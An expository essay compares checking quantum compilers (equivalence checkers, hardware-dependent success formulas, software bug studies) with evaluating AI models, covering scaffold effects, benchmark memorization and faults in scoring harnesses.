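A quantum circuit has an exact mathematical meaning, so software can check whether compilation preserved it. Enola's barrier bug makes a simple example. A CZ gate reverses the sign of the part of the state in which both qubits are 1 and leaves the other three parts alone. Written as a matrix, it has the numbers 1, 1, 1 and −1 on the diagonal. When a barrier followed a CZ gate on the same qubits, the bug turned one gate into two:

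```
Original circuit                   CZ             = diag(1, 1, 1, −1)
Compiled circuit with the bug      CZ × CZ        = diag(1, 1, 1,  1)

Compiled × inverse of original, correct compiler  = diag(1, 1, 1,  1)
Compiled × inverse of original, with the bug      = diag(1, 1, 1, −1)
```

If the compiled circuit is correct, running it and then undoing the original has no effect, so the diagonal has four ones. With the bug, a sign change remains.

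Comparing measured results could fail to detect a missing CZ gate. If both qubits start in an equal combination of 0 and 1, each of the four possible results has a probability of 25%, with or without the gate. The difference appears only if a later gate acts on the state before measurement. For example, after a Hadamard gate on the second qubit, the correct circuit gives 00 or 11, while the circuit without the CZ gate gives 00 or 10.

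Ke, Li and Li (2026), in *Irene*, present a checker for programs that also measure qubits along the way and use the results to decide what to do next. A measurement cannot be undone, so the calculation above is not enough. Irene counts two programs as equivalent if, for every possible input, they produce the same results with the same probabilities and leave the same quantum states. It works in three stages:

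1. It simplifies the gates with known identities and, where possible, checks whether one program followed by the inverse of the other does nothing.
2. If that does not settle the question, it runs both programs with symbols in place of numbers and compares the resulting expressions.
3. If they still differ in form, it compares how each program turns any input state into outputs, and passes the remaining equations to an automatic solver.

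Irene reached the right verdict on 1,584 of 1,982 pairs of programs, while the best of five other checkers was right on 1,140. Ke and colleagues then had a language model write test programs for five quantum toolkits and compared each program before and after optimization or conversion. They found 15 previously unknown compiler bugs. One was in Google's toolkit Cirq, which split a conditional gate into three instructions but attached the condition only to the first, so the other two always ran. Another was in Qiskit, which could swap two measurements that wrote to the same memory bit, so the bit ended up with the wrong result.

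Checkers have limits too. Irene timed out on 254 circuit pairs and could not decide another 124. Nasir, Shah and Alam (2026), in *Testing and Verification of Quantum Compilers through Assurance Contracts and Evidence*, stress that a timeout is not a pass, and that checking one pair proves nothing about the compiler's other output. Checkers can also contain bugs. Ke and colleagues found one in each of two other tools.

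### Does translation preserve meaning?

Khusainov and colleagues checked the positions of the atoms but do not report checking whether the compiled programs were equivalent to the inputs. The result of such a check would be harder to interpret because their adapters restore the one-qubit gates that Enola and DasAtom leave out. The checker would be comparing the input with a program produced by both the compiler and the adapter, so either could have caused a failure.

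A passing result could also mislead. Nasir and colleagues point out that a compiler outputs other information along with the circuit, such as a record of which physical qubit holds which original qubit. If the checker reconstructs that record itself, the circuit can pass even though users receive a wrong record.

Open-ended AI answers have no comparable check. An AI judge can decide that two explanations of inflation agree, but it cannot prove that they do. Code comes closer because it can be tested automatically, but tests cover only some inputs and can include requirements the task never mentioned. Shi and colleagues describe such a case in CRustBench, where models translate programs from C into Rust. The tests were written for one hand-written interface, so correct translations that defined their functions differently failed.

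Machine-checked proofs come closest to equivalence checking. A small program verifies every step, so nobody has to judge the argument. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, since a model can correctly prove a theorem that was stated wrongly.

The scores also measure different things. Most AI benchmarks test whether answers are correct, but the compiler evaluator does not test whether a circuit is correct.

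### A repeatable number can still be wrong

The compiler evaluator gives the same score every time, whereas an AI model can answer differently on each run. This consistency makes the compiler comparison look more reliable than it is, because Khusainov and colleagues used a formula they call "intentionally simple" and did not test its estimates on a quantum computer.

The formula's result depends heavily on the hardware values. They set the coherence time T₂ to 1.5 seconds, but mention that experiments with another kind of qubit, the spins of atomic nuclei, have reached up to 40 seconds. Changing only this value in their results for the 30-qubit Fourier transform, with an interaction radius of 2 µm, gives:

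| | T₂ = 1.5 s | T₂ = 40 s |
|---|---|---|
| DasAtom | 26.6% | 43.6% |
| Enola | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| DasAtom ÷ Enola | 4.9 | 1.4 |

A machine with nuclear-spin qubits would probably differ in other values too, so the second column is not a forecast. But both columns are perfectly repeatable, and they support very different conclusions about the compilers.

On real hardware, quantum programs need repeated runs too. If the true chances of success were 26.6% for DasAtom's circuit and 34.0% for HybridMapper's, as the formula estimates, it would take about 300 runs of each to separate them by two standard errors. Randomness can also hide mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe a Cirq tutorial whose example output did not match its explanation. A user attributed the mismatch to quantum randomness until a Cirq developer identified it as a bug. The tutorial had described two steps in the wrong order.

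AI evaluation has the advantage of running the actual model. Its scores are noisy, but more runs reduce the noise, whereas repeating the compiler formula doesn't correct a wrong assumption.

### The same settings for all, or the best for each?

A common set-up can put a model at a disadvantage if its developers built it for another. Zhang and colleagues express the problem by splitting the variation in agents' scores into three parts:

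```
total variance = variance between models + variance between scaffolds + interaction
```

The interaction between model and scaffold is large when a scaffold helps some models more than others. If the interaction is small, models may all score low with a common scaffold but still rank in the correct order.

Zhang and colleagues cite results for two scaffolds on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one and 34% with the other, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both scores differed by 34 points, so Claude led by 22 points with either scaffold. But o4-mini's score differed by nearly 48 points, so the gap between it and the other two models depended on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard scaffold. Switching Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Code added 9.5 points to its score.

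Shi and colleagues suggest why models react differently. In the records of individual runs, they saw that Codex and Claude Code let a model keep revising its work, while Terminus-2 leads it through planning, execution and completion without a built-in step for checking and correcting. GPT-5.4 gave up on difficult tasks more often in Terminus-2 than in Codex.

Testing all models with the same settings shows how they compare under one set of conditions, while testing each model at its best shows what a user could get from it with some effort. The second approach favours developers who spend more on tuning, and if they report the highest of many scores, some of the lead will be luck. A fair version would give every model the same tuning budget and base the final score on questions not used for tuning.

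A safety test may need each model's best settings, even if that makes the comparison less equal. When testing whether a model could help someone break into a computer network, testers have to consider a determined attacker, who would use whichever scaffold worked. One success is enough to show that the model can do it, but a failure may only mean that the set-up was poor. In OpenAI's cybersecurity test, for example, a model's score doubled in a run that hit fewer limits. Testers can try several scaffolds with generous limits, then repeat the most successful set-up on new tasks to see how much of the result was luck.

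Best settings are less useful for measuring how often a model causes harm in ordinary use. Such a test should use the instructions, tools and safeguards that users have. Prompt wording may matter too, but *EvalSafetyGap* treats this as a concern that researchers still have to test, because the evidence it cites comes from tests of ability. It recommends that safety researchers publish their prompts and try reasonable variations.

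### What outsiders can open and change

Khusainov and colleagues could add code to DasAtom that saved its internal data and correct the faulty line in Enola. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed AI model. Su and colleagues focused on open models partly because companies process prompts in undisclosed ways and may send requests to different models. A strange score could therefore come from the model itself, the hidden processing, or a request being sent to a different model.

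Comparing outputs still works without access to a model's internals. Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K2 hosts showed that one of them behaved differently, but not why. With an open model, researchers can also run it on their own computers, record the probability of every token and correct the chat template. But even an open model's abilities and errors depend on billions of numbers, so a mistake about chemistry can't be traced to a single line of code the way a bug in Enola can. Researchers can repair the software around the model much as they would repair a compiler, but changing the model itself usually takes more training.

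### Questions the model has already seen

A model that saw a benchmark's questions and answers in training can score well from memory. Translating the questions into a common format does not prevent this. Shi and colleagues cite audits of SWE-bench that traced many apparent successes to leaked solutions, memorization or weak tests. When auditors strengthened the tests, the leaderboard rankings changed.

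Compilers do not memorize circuits the way AI models can memorize exam questions, although developers can tune a compiler to the standard examples. Anyone who suspects such tuning can generate a new circuit, and its correct behaviour follows from its gates. For an AI model, someone has to write a new question and check its answer.

A common harness can at least make memorization easier to notice, because researchers can run old and new questions under the same conditions. In the re-test of reasoning models, for example, Oat-Zero's gain on the 2024 AIME questions almost disappeared on the 2025 questions. Memorization is one possible reason, but the new questions may also have been too hard for either model to show a gain.

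Sharing full records of questions and answers allows re-scoring, but it also puts the questions in one more place from which they could reach a future model. The harness from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* exports total scores and settings to Every Eval Ever but leaves out the questions for ethical reasons, so nobody can re-score the answers from that record.

### Faults where one format meets another

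The analogy is strongest for the software around the models. Adapters, scorers and the programs that serve models are ordinary code and break in similar ways to quantum software. In *Are We Testing the Wrong Quantum Bugs?*, Saad, Sabit and colleagues (2026) collected 410 confirmed bugs reported in ten quantum software projects between July 2024 and July 2026. The largest group was 66 errors in how compilers transform programs. Another 20 bugs involved converting between formats, and 18 involved saving and reloading data. Qiskit and PennyLane supplied 310 of the 410 bugs, so the proportions may not hold for quantum software in general.

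Several of the bugs closely resemble faults in AI evaluation:

| Kind of fault | Quantum software | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless detail of the text matters | Qiskit could not reload a saved circuit if a register's name began with "ancilla" | SWE-Bench Pro rejected a correct change if the file did not end with a line break |
| Another program's update changes the result | A PennyLane function failed with a new version of the library PyZX | A new version of pandas changed which questions HELM selected |
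| Code mishandles a valid type of data | Qiskit treated a quantum state as an operation and returned a result of the wrong size | DROP's scorer did not recognize "10" and "10.0" as the same number |

Saad and colleagues also looked at a common method of testing quantum software, in which researchers plant faults and see whether the tests find them. The four tools they examined mostly plant faults in the circuit, such as a wrong or missing gate. Only 23 of the 410 real bugs belonged to a type that these tools can plant.

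Harness developers could make a similar mistake by testing a scorer only with right and wrong answers. Most of the scoring faults in the AI cases involved correct answers in an unexpected form, so a better test would take answers with known scores and add line breaks, boxes and units, or remove fields.

Saad and colleagues recommend testing conversions directly, for example by saving a program, loading it again and checking that nothing has changed. The same check would work for evaluation records. If a developer converted an unmarked answer into the Every Eval Ever format and back, the converter that stores missing marks as zeros would return it marked wrong.
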